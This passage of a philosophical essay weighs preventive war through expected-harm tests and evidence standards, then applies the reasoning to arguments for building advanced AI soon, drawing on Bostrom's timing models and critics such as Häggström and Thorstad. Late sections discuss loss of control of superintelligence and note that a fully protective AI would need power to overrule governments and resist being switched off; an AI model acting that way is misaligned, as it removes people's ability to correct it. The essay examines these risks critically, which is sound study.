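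Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration obviously had not treated every 1 per cent threat as certain. Even in the original case, it did not invade Pakistan. The Pakistani authorities had detained two of the scientists that October, and Tenet flew to Islamabad to press for more action. That seems a sensible response to a small chance of a terrible attack, and it did not require treating the attack as certain.

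### Narrower permissions

In 2004, the philosopher David Luban defended the more limited view that a state may sometimes use preventive force against a serious threat from a rogue state. He defined a rogue state as a militaristic state with an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm. He rejected a general permission for preventive war because it would make wars too frequent.

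All of these features bear on whether the state will attack, unlike some items on the White House's list. Luban therefore drops the requirement that an attack be near, but still wants evidence that it is likely. But that evidence is about a type of state rather than a particular plan. By 2002 Iraq had invaded two neighbours and used chemical weapons, so it fitted most of the description, but the intelligence about its current weapons was wrong.

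Jamal Nabulsi proposed a condition of "sufficient risk" in 2020. The phrase is close to Walzer's "sufficient threat", but a threat in his sense requires visible hostility and active preparation. Risk, in its usual sense, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a risk might be sufficient because the possible harm is enormous, even if the other side has done very little. Anyone who uses such a condition has to decide how far a larger harm can make up for a lower probability.

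Economists have a standard way of making that trade-off. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model a state's decision to use force against a rogue state and conclude that under certain conditions it may be proper to extend the right of self-defence to "preemptive self-defense". They contrast this with defence against an imminent threat, so they mean what most philosophers call prevention.

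In December 2004, Eric Posner's father, the federal judge Richard Posner, published a simpler calculation in *Preventive War* (Posner 2004), which asked whether a remote danger could ever justify going to war. Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) reprinted his example to mock it. In the example, an adversary has a 50 per cent chance of attacking once it has built up its forces. The attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Spending 15 more on defence would reduce the expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today would cost only 5 and would remove the danger completely. Posner concluded that the strike is justified because 5 is less than 35, and he compared it to stopping Germany from reoccupying the Rhineland in 1936.

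Posner's figures cover only the losses to the country that strikes first. If the strike also did 40 units of harm to people on the other side, its total would be 45, which is more than the total for better defences. The Rhineland example also favours striking first for reasons that the numbers leave out. Germany broke two treaties by sending troops there, so France would have been responding to a wrong that had already happened, and everybody now knows what Hitler did next. *Invading the Moon* (Healy 2004) argues that we can learn about the scope and limits of a technique from such calculations, but nothing decisive about what to do.

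The harm done by acting is easy to overlook. The political scientist Michael Doyle set out four criteria for striking first. In *Striking First*, a Cato Institute review of his book, the reviewer complains that cost is not one of them. Yet Doyle's own argument against attacking Iran relied on both the "likely immense costs" of a war and the uncertainty of the threat.

### The expected-harm test

A simple test includes these costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, H the harm it would do, e the share of that harm which acting would remove, and K the harm done by acting. The test is to act if

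p × e × H > K

Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people, and that a preventive war would remove half of that harm, perhaps because it would destroy only some of the weapons. The expected number of deaths prevented, p × e × H, is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000,000, or 50,000. A government that follows the test may start the war if it expects to kill fewer than 50,000 people.

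If the 1 per cent estimate is accurate, 99 of every 100 such wars will be against states that would not have attacked. If each war kills 49,000 people, a hundred wars kill 4.9 million and prevent, on average, 5 million deaths, half the toll of one attack. The policy then saves 100,000 lives overall, but about 4.85 million people die in wars that prevented nothing. There is also a 37 per cent chance that none of the hundred states would have attacked, in which case all 4.9 million die for no benefit.

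Buying fire insurance follows similar arithmetic, and it isn't foolish even though most buyers never have a fire. But they pay their own premiums, whereas most of the people killed in a preventive war may be foreigners who never agreed to it. If McMahan is right, the mere likelihood that their government will attack doesn't make them liable to be killed. The war would then need a lesser-evil justification, and a war that averts 50,001 deaths and causes 50,000 isn't clearly the lesser evil, even though it passes the arithmetic test.

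The test must also compare war with the best alternative, rather than with doing nothing. If sanctions and inspections would remove 40 per cent of the expected harm without killing anyone, a war that removes 50 per cent adds only 10 percentage points. The number of deaths it could justify falls from 50,000 to 10,000. Necessity therefore still matters, but only through e, and a government can easily overstate e by assuming that everything except war will fail.

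### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Dividing both sides of the test by e × H shows how likely an attack has to be before a government may act. The probability must be higher than K divided by e × H, so it falls as the possible harm rises. For a war that kills 50,000 people and removes half of the danger, the minimum is:

- 1 per cent if the attack would kill 10 million people
- 0.1 per cent if it would kill 100 million
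- about one in 80,000 if it would kill all 8 billion people alive.

Some philosophers also include in the harm of extinction all the future people who would never be born. If there would be trillions of them, the minimum probability needed to justify a war is so low that almost any story about extinction could meet it.

The test justifies the war only if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 80,000, but nobody can reliably tell that chance from one in 8 million when the kind of catastrophe is new. In *Consequentialism for beginners* (Crooked Timber, 2004), the economist John Quiggin objects to applying this reasoning to "improbable catastrophes with incalculable consequences". He argues that it might suit perfectly rational people who always update their probabilities correctly, but that humans don't reason that way. He sees this as a reason to take rules such as "don't engage in pre-emptive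 wars" seriously instead of deciding each case by calculation.

Better reasoning would not remove the whole problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep his promise, but whatever probability he names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. An official who wants a war can likewise claim a value of H large enough to outweigh any low probability.

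Ignoring very small probabilities causes problems too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of ranking risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up a sure benefit, however good, for a minute chance of something vastly better. It may permit passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third. So the mugger's victims can't solve their problem just by choosing a cleverer formula, though they can still ask where the mugger's probability came from.

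### A minimum probability

One remedy is to forbid preventive force whenever an attack is less likely than, say, 5 per cent. This would rule out acting on Cheney's 1 per cent chance or on the promise of Pascal's mugger.

Whether a danger reaches the floor depends on how a government describes it. A 1 per cent chance of attack each year is below the floor, but the chance over ten years is almost 10 per cent, which is above it. If ten independent adversaries each have a 4 per cent chance of attacking, each is below the floor, yet the chance that at least one attacks is about 34 per cent. The floor would also forbid a strike that kills one person to remove a 4 per cent chance of losing 10 million. And it can't sensibly cover precautions that harm nobody, since people rightly fit smoke alarms even though a fire in any given year is unlikely.

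A floor on overall risk, not just probability, avoids some of these problems. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) argue that no state may demand zero risk, because a state that uses force to reduce its own risk transfers risk to outsiders, many of them innocent. Once a state reaches what they call a "morally legitimate bearable risk", it may not make others less safe to become safer still. They developed this idea mainly to decide when a war must end, but they regard the question of how early a war may begin as its mirror image.

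Blum and Luban admit that it's hard to say how much risk is bearable, but they offer a rough check. If people demand much stricter protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or pollution, they are probably valuing risk irrationally. For instance, if a government would kill 49,000 foreigners to halve a 1 per cent chance of an attack, but wouldn't pay for vaccine stockpiles that would halve the chance of an equally deadly epidemic, its concern is probably not expected deaths. Blum and Luban allow that people may reasonably fear violence more than other dangers of the same size, so the check creates only a presumption of irrationality. It is also little help to a country whose neighbours are so hostile that no peaceful policy would bring the risk down to a bearable level.

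### A standard of evidence

Two estimates of 1 per cent can rest on very different evidence. An engineer may say that a type of valve fails 1 per cent of the time because 100 of the 10,000 she tested failed. An official may give the same figure for a threat because he can't rule it out. The expected-harm test gives both figures the same weight, which is a good reason to ask for evidence separately.

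Writers on the law of war have long disagreed about how much evidence is enough to justify a first strike. In *The Ethics of Preventive War*, Chatterjee summarises the philosopher Larry May's contrast between two early writers. Alberico Gentili thought a first strike could be justified even with little evidence that a danger was imminent. Hugo Grotius was more cautious, because the feared attack might never come and the fear might be a pretext. May places the Bush doctrine closer to Gentili's view. In *Preventive war is wrong*, Reichberg and Syse (2025) side with Grotius in opposing the June 2025 attacks on Iran, and begin from his observation that fear of being wronged strongly drives people to do wrong.

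Honest mistakes also make the expected-harm test too permissive. Suppose analysts study 1,000 possible threats, of which 100 carry a 1 per cent chance of attack and 900 carry none. They rate the 100 correctly but wrongly rate 90 of the harmless cases at 1 per cent too. The average chance of attack across the 190 threats rated at 1 per cent is then only about 0.5 per cent, so the permitted number of deaths in the worked example should fall from 50,000 to about 26,000. False alarms make up a larger share of the threats rated at 1 per cent when real threats are rarer.

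A strict standard of evidence can forbid strikes that would save lives on average. Suppose a government must show that an attack is more likely than not, and there is a 40 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. A strike that would kill 1,000 people and halve the danger would save about 2 million lives on average, but the government would not be allowed to launch it. Governments also know least about new or secret weapons, so a standard strict enough to prevent most mistakes would rule out action in many of the cases that led people to suggest lowering the bar.

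The evidence required could instead depend on how much harm the response would do. Suspicion is enough to justify questioning a scientist or guarding a laboratory, but not starting a war. Courts already work roughly this way, since a judge needs less evidence to authorise a search than a jury needs to convict. By this standard, Cheney was right to want a quick response to the report from Kandahar, but he should not have separated the response from the analysis. A government that has only weak evidence and no option short of war must still accept the danger.

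Governments can often get better evidence by waiting. Quiggin's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (Crooked Timber, 2004) compares war, whose consequences are highly unpredictable, with waiting a few months, during which a threat either grows or fades. A state that waits may have to fight later on worse terms, but Quiggin thinks advocates of striking first tend to exaggerate this risk. In Iraq, the alternative to invading in March 2003 was to let the UN inspectors under Hans Blix finish their work.

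Suppose the war in the worked example would kill 40,000 people, and waiting six months for inspections would reduce the share of the harm that the war could prevent from 50 to 40 per cent. Acting now would save 50,000 lives on average and kill 40,000 people, a net gain of 10,000 lives. If the inspections reveal for certain whether the threat is real, the government will fight only in the one case in a hundred where it is. The war would then save 4 million lives and kill 40,000 people. Averaged over all hundred cases, waiting would save a net 39,600 lives, almost four times as many as acting now.

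Real inspectors are less reliable, and an adversary may attack while they work. But the example suggests that acting on a 1 per cent chance is justified only if the window for acting will close before better evidence can arrive.

### Extra weight on the harm one does

Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. The test can reflect this by multiplying K by a weight, w, so a government may act only if p × e × H is greater than w × K. With a weight of 10, the war in the example may kill at most 5,000 people instead of 50,000. This brings the test closer to a lesser-evil justification and gives some protection against mistaken estimates.

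But a large enough H can overcome any fixed weight. If the attack would kill 100 million people instead of 10 million, the limit goes back up to 50,000. An infinite weight would prevent this, but it would also forbid killing one innocent person to save a million, which few people accept. There may be a reasonable weight between 10 and infinity, but nobody has a convincing way to find it.

It is also unclear which deaths should get the extra weight. If a preventive strike leads the enemy to shell a third country, the enemy kills the victims, but the government that struck first helped cause their deaths. A government also has special duties to its own citizens, yet with a weight of 10 it would have to let nine of them die rather than kill one foreigner who is not liable. Many voters would find that hard to accept.

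### When acting could itself be catastrophic

So far K has been a known number, but a preventive war can also go catastrophically wrong. Let q be the probability that acting causes a separate catastrophe, and C the harm that catastrophe would do. The test then becomes

p × e × H > K + q × C

In the example, the left side is 50,000. If the war has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off a larger war that kills 10 million people, q × C is also 50,000. The war then fails the test even if the strike itself kills nobody. A decision may therefore depend on whether one small probability is 1 per cent and another is 0.5 per cent, and intelligence services can't measure either that precisely.

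Appeals to precaution don't settle whether to attack, because attacking and holding back could each lead to catastrophe. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons in 2001. An invasion to stop its scientists from helping al-Qaeda could have brought down the government and scattered those weapons, and the chance of that was surely above 1 per cent. Someone who treated every 1 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism as a certainty would have had the same reason to invade as to stay out. The adversary may also expect the strike and attack first, a danger Healy mentions, and this would raise q further.

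During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American military chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were ready to fire. They argued that the chance to prevent a very large possible harm, H, was closing. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. American planners did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had dozens of tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. Even a careful official applying the test that week could have left out its most important term, the chance that those warheads would be used.

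Waiting isn't always the cautious choice either, since a government that waits may lose a city. Waiting is usually easier to reverse, because a government can still start a war next month but can't undo one it started today. That advantage shrinks as the time left to act runs out, and it disappears if missing the chance to act would be just as permanent, as it would be for the patient in the Paralysis Case.

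## The defensive argument for accepting AI risk now

Some people defend developing advanced AI much as others defend preventive war. They admit that it could cause a catastrophe, but they expect it to prevent others, especially pandemics and wars. Developers who act on this argument expose everyone to a new danger, even though they attack no one, so they too have to show that the harm they may prevent is greater than the harm they may cause.

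Most of the discussion is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Some is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can do.

### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If nothing changes, a pandemic or a war will probably cause a catastrophe sooner or later.
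2. Advanced AI would greatly reduce that risk, for example by designing vaccines quickly or helping governments to settle disputes.
3. Until somebody builds it, people remain exposed, because nothing else would reduce the risk nearly as much.
4. The risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe is smaller than the risk it would remove.
5. So people should accept the AI risk now.

Step 3 corresponds to the necessity condition and step 4 to proportionality. None of the steps requires a catastrophe to be imminent, so this is an argument for prevention. Waiting also doesn't usually mean losing the chance to act. A country that waits a year to bomb a reactor may never get another chance, but people can still build advanced AI in 2045 if they don't build it this year, unless a catastrophe stops them first.

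Step 4 compares building AI with never building it, so even if all four premises are true, it might still be better to wait until researchers have made AI safer. To conclude that we should build AI now, we also have to assume that waiting would not lower the AI risk by more than the background risk that builds up in the meantime.

Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He reasoned that people will probably have to face the risks of superintelligence eventually. If it arrives before advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism, it may protect them from nanotechnology as well. If nanotechnology arrives first, they have to survive the risks of both. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

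This argument is right about which technology should come first, but not necessarily about how soon. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance falls to 76 per cent. But if the delay also gives researchers time to halve the AI risk, the chance rises to about 86 per cent, so waiting is better.

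Twenty years later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) well above 2 per cent, because of threats such as nuclear war and climate change. So he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

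Aaronson's numbers support step 4 only weakly. If AI is exactly as likely to destroy humanity as to save it, it adds about as much risk as it removes, so any case for building it has to rest on its other benefits. He has since become more worried. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommended the book of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He also wished he had reached his current position earlier.

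Other people find step 4 easy because they think the risk from AI is negligible. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reports that Ng, a well-known AI scientist, did not share his peers' concerns about extinction. Anyone who agrees with him hardly needs a defensive argument, since curing a few diseases would be reason enough to build AI.

### Building first to forestall a rival

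In the version about war, the danger is that a rival will build advanced AI first and use it to attack or dominate everyone else. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies gain a lead by scaling up quickly and restricting their adversaries' access to chips. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to build it before China did.

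This version does have an identifiable adversary and a closing window, because a country that comes second may never catch up. But the danger from a rival's AI isn't background risk in the sense of step 1, because it would not exist if nobody built advanced AI. And if the main worry is losing control of a superintelligence, it may not matter much which country builds it. Building first might prevent domination by a rival, but not a loss of control, which a hurried project could make more likely. The argument therefore works best for someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to control and the rival would use it very badly.

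The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which the United States started because it feared a German atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that three of them examined the problem and found this very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender had removed the threat that justified the hurry.

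The physicists were right about the atmosphere, and by then the United States also wanted the bomb for the war with Japan. But the example shows how a project can outlast the defensive reason for it. A government that accepts AI risk because of a rival should say in advance what it would do if the rival fell behind or agreed to stop.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk from AI differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast is a small sample, and the most detailed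 recent case for building superintelligence soon doesn't fit the pattern. It allows for the possibility that the risk is very high, and its conclusion depends largely on whose interests are counted.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. A patient with advanced heart disease might live for several more months without an operation, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it would also lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

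He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises average life expectancy if

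(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only what would raise average life expectancy, and most people would not accept a gamble for that reason alone. Bostrom notes that few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

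In his later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting about eight months gives the highest life expectancy. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes low. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because people would go on dying while AI became hardly any safer. With no progress at all, launching at once gives the highest life expectancy in the model, even at a risk of 95 per cent.

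Discounting future years usually lengthens the wait. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, it grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. This makes the best policy more cautious but leaves the overall pattern the same.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The paper's best-known result comes from splitting the wait into the period before somebody can build AGI and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress in the first period, because researchers can only study earlier systems. In the second, they can test the real system directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

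Under these assumptions, a year of waiting improves safety much more after AGI exists than before. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly during the pause. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

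This advice is sensible if the finished system teaches researchers much more than its predecessors did, and if the developers can stop when they reach it. Bostrom argues for the first condition. The second is more doubtful, since he says that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors. If competition makes the pause impossible, people will follow only the first half of the advice and reach the most dangerous stage sooner.

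He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm. It might, for example, drive development into secret or military programmes, or come so early that nobody is willing to pause again later. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but many of them apply to his own short pause as well as to the longer ones he opposes.

### Ageing is a threat that has already arrived

The paper is an awkward source for the argument about pandemics and wars, because the main threat in it is ageing. Bostrom says superintelligence could also help to avoid war and counter new bioweapons, but the jump from 40 years to 1,400 comes from much lower death rates in old age, and ageing already kills people every day. His patient is already ill, whereas a society that fears a pandemic in 2050 is more like a healthy person considering heart surgery because of a family history of heart disease.

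We can test how much the result depends on AI preventing deaths from ageing by assuming that it would prevent only deaths from future pandemics and wars. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. If future pandemics and wars account for 0.2 percentage points of that rate, removing them would raise life expectancy to about 43.5 years. The highest AI risk worth taking would then fall from 97 per cent to 8 per cent.

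Even as an argument about ageing, the paper may overstate the harm of waiting. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. His model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times as many. If we put 0.8 per cent into his timing formula instead, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true figure is probably lower, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it is likely to be years rather than months.

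Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, so extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a delay of a few decades matters much less. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. He says in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he originally planned to include it and that it "might never get done".

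He said there that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more complex view and was worth studying alone. Philosophers often study views this way. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another thought the view closer to ordinary opinion than its critics admit, since most people worry far more about their parents' health than about the distant future. Both have a point. People plainly care less about future generations than about their own families, but that doesn't mean they would be indifferent if there were no future generations at all.

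### Häggström's reply

Bostrom's paper dismayed Häggström, who says that Bostrom has strongly influenced his own views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because if anyone complains that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only describing what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks that a writer with Bostrom's influence is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if superintelligence may arrive before he publishes the rest.

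This criticism concerns how people will use the paper and doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. But he also writes, without repeating it, that the appropriate analogy is surgery, not Russian roulette. A reader who remembers only the analogy will take away a stronger conclusion than the paper supports.

Häggström's second objection is that the models mostly count how long people live and how good their lives are, while many people also care whether humanity continues. He guesses that the average person would not accept a 95 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, or a 20 per cent risk, or even 1 per cent. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

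On the forum, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the related objection that real patients decide about their own surgery, whereas in these models a planner calculates what is best for them. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can still be useful to a patient, whoever makes the decision. On preferences, he had argued in the paper that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

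Häggström offers no survey to support his guess, and people's answers to such a strange question might not be very stable. But Bostrom has no direct evidence either. He takes his figure for how quickly extra years lose their value from health economics, which studies choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value their thousandth year in the same way. Häggström's objection is strongest against Bostrom's most extreme conclusion, the limit of 97 per cent, because that figure depends on giving nearly full weight to all the extra centuries.

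### How long to wait when the threat is in the future

To see what the defensive argument implies for pandemics and wars, we can leave ageing out and ask only about humanity's survival. Bostrom cites a simple model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. Let r be the yearly background risk, and let q(t) be the one-off risk that AI causes a catastrophe if people launch it after t years. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, and the probability that it survives both is

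e^(−rt) × (1 − q(t))

This probability is highest when

−q′(t) = r(1 − q(t))

The left side is the rate at which the AI risk is falling. The right side is the background risk multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if AI would have destroyed humanity anyway. Waiting longer improves the odds as long as the left side is larger, so the time to launch is when the two sides become equal.

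Suppose the AI risk is 20 per cent today and falls by about a tenth each year, so that q(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t). Then the left side is 0.1 × q(t), and people should launch when the AI risk has fallen to r ÷ (r + 0.1).

| Background risk per year | Background risk over a century | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% | 23 years | 2% | 94% |
| 1% | 63% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
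| 2% | 86% | under 2 years | 17% | just over 80% |

Launching at once gives an 80 per cent chance of survival in every row. At a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, hurrying would be a serious mistake because it would lower the chance of survival by almost 14 percentage points. At 2 per cent, it hardly matters whether people launch now or in two years. But a background risk of 2 per cent a year means about a six in seven chance that humanity is destroyed within a century, so an argument for launching almost immediately has to assume that the world without AI is very dangerous.

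Misjudging r in either direction can lower the chance of survival. If people wait 23 years because they think the risk is 0.2 per cent when it is really 2 per cent, their chance of survival falls from 80 to 62 per cent. If they make the opposite mistake and launch after two years, it falls from 94 to 83 per cent. Someone who considers the two values of r equally likely should wait about seven and a half years. The model therefore gives some support to the worry about waiting too long, but it does not support launching at once.

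Delay is valuable only if people use the time to make AI safer, and the rate of progress matters. If the AI risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait at a background risk of 0.2 per cent would still be about 18 years, but waiting that long would improve the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

Bostrom's formula is nearly the same as this one. The main difference is that he uses an individual's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year where this model uses the background risk to humanity. That change accounts for most of the difference between his wait of eight months and a wait of 23 years.

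### What the model takes for granted

The model is useful mainly because its assumptions are easy to see, and several of them are questionable:

- AI is risky only once. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström warns that a developer who accepts 2 per cent for one new model will presumably accept it for the next. After 35 such releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive.
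- Waiting makes AI safer at a steady rate. If most progress has to wait until researchers have a finished system, as Bostrom thinks, an early pause achieves less than the model implies.
- The background risk stays the same during the wait. Bostrom fears that AI systems just short of AGI could raise it, by helping people to make bioweapons for instance. Better vaccines, arms control or narrower AI might lower it.
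- All catastrophes are equally bad. If a typical war or pandemic would kill a tenth of humanity and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a yearly risk of 2 per cent should count as only 0.2 per cent, and the best wait goes back to 23 years.
- One decision-maker chooses the date, with no race against competitors.
- A successful launch ends the background risk for good.

The last assumption matters most. If some yearly risk remains after the launch, and it never falls, humanity will certainly die out in the end whatever it does. We then have to compare how long it can expect to survive instead of whether it survives. If s is the yearly risk that remains, the best time to launch is when

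−q′(t) = r(1 − q(t)) − s

If AI halves the background risk instead of ending it, the best wait rises from 23 years to 30 when the background risk is 0.2 per cent, and from under two years to almost nine when it is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk after launch, s, is as large as the background risk, r, people should never launch. This could happen even if AI prevented every pandemic, because AI itself might keep posing a risk every year.

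### Whether the protection would last

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad shows that the value of reducing the risk of extinction, from any cause, depends heavily on whether the reduction is permanent. Many philosophers consider such efforts enormously valuable because they might save a vast future. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Removing all the risk in this century would add just one more, because the risk would return in the next.

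The same reasoning applies to an AI that protects people for a limited time. Suppose it removes all background risk for one century and then stops working, perhaps because attackers have found ways round it. Humanity could expect to survive for five centuries after a successful launch, compared with four without one. Launching would therefore be worth it only if the AI risk were below 20 per cent, the same as the background risk the AI removes. Ten centuries of protection would justify an AI risk of up to about 71 per cent. If the protection lasted for ever, launching would be better than never building AI at any risk short of certain extinction, although waiting might be better still.

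Thorstad's result creates a problem for people who think the world is very dangerous. If the danger will continue, humanity is likely to die out in one of the next few centuries even if it survives this one, so a higher background risk doesn't necessarily make reducing it more valuable. Pessimism about the present supports a great effort to reduce risk only if we are living through what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils, after which the risk drops sharply.

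He finds that the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Suppose people cut this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent a century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk instead falls to 1 per cent a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century with either later risk.

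Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will bring such a drop. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Protective technology can also add to the danger. His example is a system for deflecting asteroids, which some experts oppose because people could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

However, he leaves open the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every major risk. He says this question is too difficult to settle in the same paper. So the defensive argument could still be right, but his work shows that it needs a much stronger version of step 2, in which AI reduces the risk to almost nothing and keeps it there for a very long time.

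That stronger version makes step 4 harder to defend. An AI that only designs vaccines needs little power over people, but it can't stop a war. An AI that could prevent every war and every engineered pandemic for centuries would need the power to overrule governments, monitor laboratories and resist being switched off. If its goals were wrong, or the wrong people controlled it, nobody could correct the mistake. The more complete and lasting the protection, the more damage a failed launch could do, so it's a mistake to weigh the benefits of the most powerful systems against the risks of much weaker ones.

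## Who may be exposed to harm for the sake of prevention

People who agree about how likely and how bad an attack would be can still disagree about whom a government may harm to prevent it. The expected-harm test counts every death equally, whatever the victim has done, while Ferzan and McMahan think it matters a great deal whether the victim did anything to become liable to be harmed. AI makes this disagreement more pressing because almost none of the people it might kill have threatened anyone.

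### The Future Killer Case

In McMahan's Future Killer Case, scientists discover a rare combination of genes, and more than 99 per cent of the people who have it become serial killers, even after the best available treatment. Tests show that a five-year-old boy has it. His parents brought him in because he torments animals, bullies his playmates and has a morbid fascination with serial killers, but he has not committed a crime. McMahan asks whether society may lock him up for life.

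The evidence against the boy is better than the evidence for almost any preventive war. If locking him up still seems unjust, the reason can't be a lack of evidence. McMahan supposes that punishment serves only to protect the public. Even then, he argues, we could insist on punishing only people who have committed an offence, because a person becomes liable to punishment only by doing something.

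Locking up the boy would therefore be more like quarantine, which is justified by the need to protect other people rather than by anything the patient has done. The boy would still have his right to freedom, but public safety would override it, so society would owe him compensation. It does not owe this to a convicted murderer, who has weakened or lost that right through his own act. Society also could not justify killing the boy just to be more certain of stopping him. McMahan thinks killing him might be proportionate only if nothing else would work.

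### Three ways to become liable before an attack

McMahan thinks people can become liable to preventive force before they attack anyone, and he describes three ways in which this can happen.

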